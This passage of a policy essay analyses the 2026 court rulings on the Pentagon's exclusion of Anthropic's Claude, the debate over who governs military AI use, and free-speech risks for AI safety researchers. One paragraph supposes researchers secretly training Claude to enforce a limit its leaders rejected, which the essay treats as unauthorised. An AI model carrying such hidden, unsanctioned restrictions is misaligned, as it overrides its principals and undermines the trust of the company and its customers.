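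Henderson thought the majority had read "manipulate" too broadly. In her view, Congress wanted to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, not from an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor must now agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Her warning is well founded, because every software maker controls what its product does, and most products block some uses. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, calls the decision troubling and criticizes the uncertainty for contractors. The law also required Hegseth to determine that removing Claude was necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure was reasonably available. But these safeguards protect a company only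 if judges are willing to question the Secretary's findings, and this majority largely accepted Hegseth's findings.

### Where the rulings conflict

| | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law on supply chain risk | Defence procurement law of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct it covers | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon thought essential |
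| Notice and a hearing | The government should have given both before acting | Prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| What the Pentagon may do | Choose another supplier, but not blacklist Anthropic | Remove Claude and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, because the two statutes are worded differently. The two accounts of why the government acted are harder to reconcile, since they concern the same officials in the same week.

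Part of the explanation is that Lin was reviewing much wider penalties. A supplier's refusal of a contract term is reason enough for the Pentagon to stop using its product and to keep it out of contractors' military work. It does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to drop Claude, or why contractors had to end their non-military business with Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit ruled only on the narrower exclusion, so both courts could be right about motive. But if Hegseth ordered that exclusion as part of the same public punishment, the majority was too quick to accept the government's explanation.

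In *Of Free Speech Claims and Supply Chain Risks*, Calvert (2026) describes Anthropic as claiming that the government punished it for "publicly expressing—and sticking to" its limits. Legally, expressing a limit is speech, but sticking to it in a contract negotiation is conduct, and a customer may respond to that conduct by buying elsewhere. When a company does both, a court has to work out which one the officials were reacting to.

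On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same three judges or before the full court. Anthropic argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreigners to potentially every contractor, and had ignored plain evidence of retaliation, according to The Vanguard USA. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal question important enough for the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing that month.

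The government had also appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, while other agencies may use Claude.

### Who should decide how the military uses AI

The Trump administration answers that Americans elected a president, not Amodei, to command the armed forces. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the President and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology is dangerous even if it intends no sabotage. This argument is serious, because soldiers who have planned an operation around a tool cannot stop halfway to negotiate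 with its maker. The administration also has the chain of authorisation that Erman and Furendal ask for, from voters to the president to the secretary, and Anthropic has none. If every leading developer adopted the same two limits, a few executives would in effect have made military policy. But a mandate to command soldiers does not extend to a private company's staff. The phrase "all lawful uses" also leaves officials to judge what is lawful until somebody takes them to court, which seldom happens with secret programmes.

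Anthropic's supporters answer that a company can decline to sell a product without deciding how the military fights. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* quotes Lin as saying in March that if the Pentagon was worried about the chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Hegseth had said that other suppliers were available. Groups that filed briefs on Anthropic's side in Washington included retired senior officers, the American Civil Liberties Union, Catholic theologians and the Taxpayers Protection Alliance Foundation (2026), so the principle appeals to many people who have no particular fear of AI. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. However, Anthropic wanted to take the contract and set limits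 on it, which a right to stay out of military work does not cover. Refusal also becomes more like a veto when a customer depends on the product and few rivals can replace it. Anthropic was the first leading developer on classified networks, according to the National Law Review, and the Pentagon allowed 180 days to remove its products. Anthropic reduced this problem by stating its limits beforehand and offering to help the Pentagon switch.

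Congress could settle the question for both sides. Amodei's argument about surveillance supports this, since Congress wrote the existing law and can update it. Henderson's dissent also depends on what Congress intended in 2018. A statute could ban fully autonomous weapons, or allow them under stated conditions, and it would bind every supplier and every later administration. Anthropic's contract bound only the users of Claude, and the Pentagon could avoid it by buying from another company. Legislators could question soldiers, researchers and civil liberties groups in public, and voters could remove legislators who chose badly. Courts would no longer have to settle an argument about weapons by interpreting the word "manipulate". But Congress moves slowly. It had passed no comprehensive AI law by October 2026, although The Vanguard USA mentions a Senate bill on incident reporting by the Pentagon's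 large AI suppliers. Congress also cannot foresee every use, and the executive decides until Congress acts. Congress might also authorise what Anthropic refused to allow. That would give the military a clearer mandate, but a company could still object to taking part, and Congress would have to decide whether to force it.

### Researchers with no product to withhold

Most AI safety researchers have nothing that the Pentagon needs. A professor who publishes a paper against autonomous weapons has no product to withhold, so Anthropic's conduct is poor evidence that safety researchers in general have acquired a veto. Hegseth negotiated with Amodei because Amodei controlled Claude, so his bargaining power is also poor evidence of what scientific advice can achieve. Few researchers could pause a leading company's training or fund an election campaign, as Anthropic also did that year.

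The researchers who train Claude have some of this power, because they build refusals into a product that other people rely on. They exercise it on the company's behalf, and its leaders can overrule them. If they secretly trained Claude to follow a limit that the leaders had rejected, neither the company nor its customers would have agreed to it, and the Pentagon's fear of sabotage would be justified.

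A researcher who only argues is in a much safer legal position. Lin treated public criticism of the government's AI policy as speech with the strongest constitutional protection. The D.C. Circuit majority upheld the exclusion, reasoning that the Pentagon was responding to a refused contract term, not to advocacy. The ruling therefore does not generally permit officials to punish someone for a paper or an open letter.

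Researchers who work for the government have less protection for their speech. When the government restricts what its employees say, courts weigh its interests as an employer against their right to speak, and they have extended this test to independent contractors. Lin declined to apply the test to Anthropic because the penalties went far beyond ending a contract, and added that the company would have won under it anyway. The test would be more likely to apply to a safety researcher at a federal testing institute, or to one who lost a consulting contract after criticising the agency that hired her.

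Employees of AI companies may also have reason to keep quiet. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if the full penalties took effect, and a manager at another company could easily conclude that employing an outspoken researcher is too great a financial risk. In a brief to the Northern District of California, 38 employees from across the industry warned that the penalties would chill "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology. At a hearing, the government's lawyer would not say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the President would violate the First Amendment.
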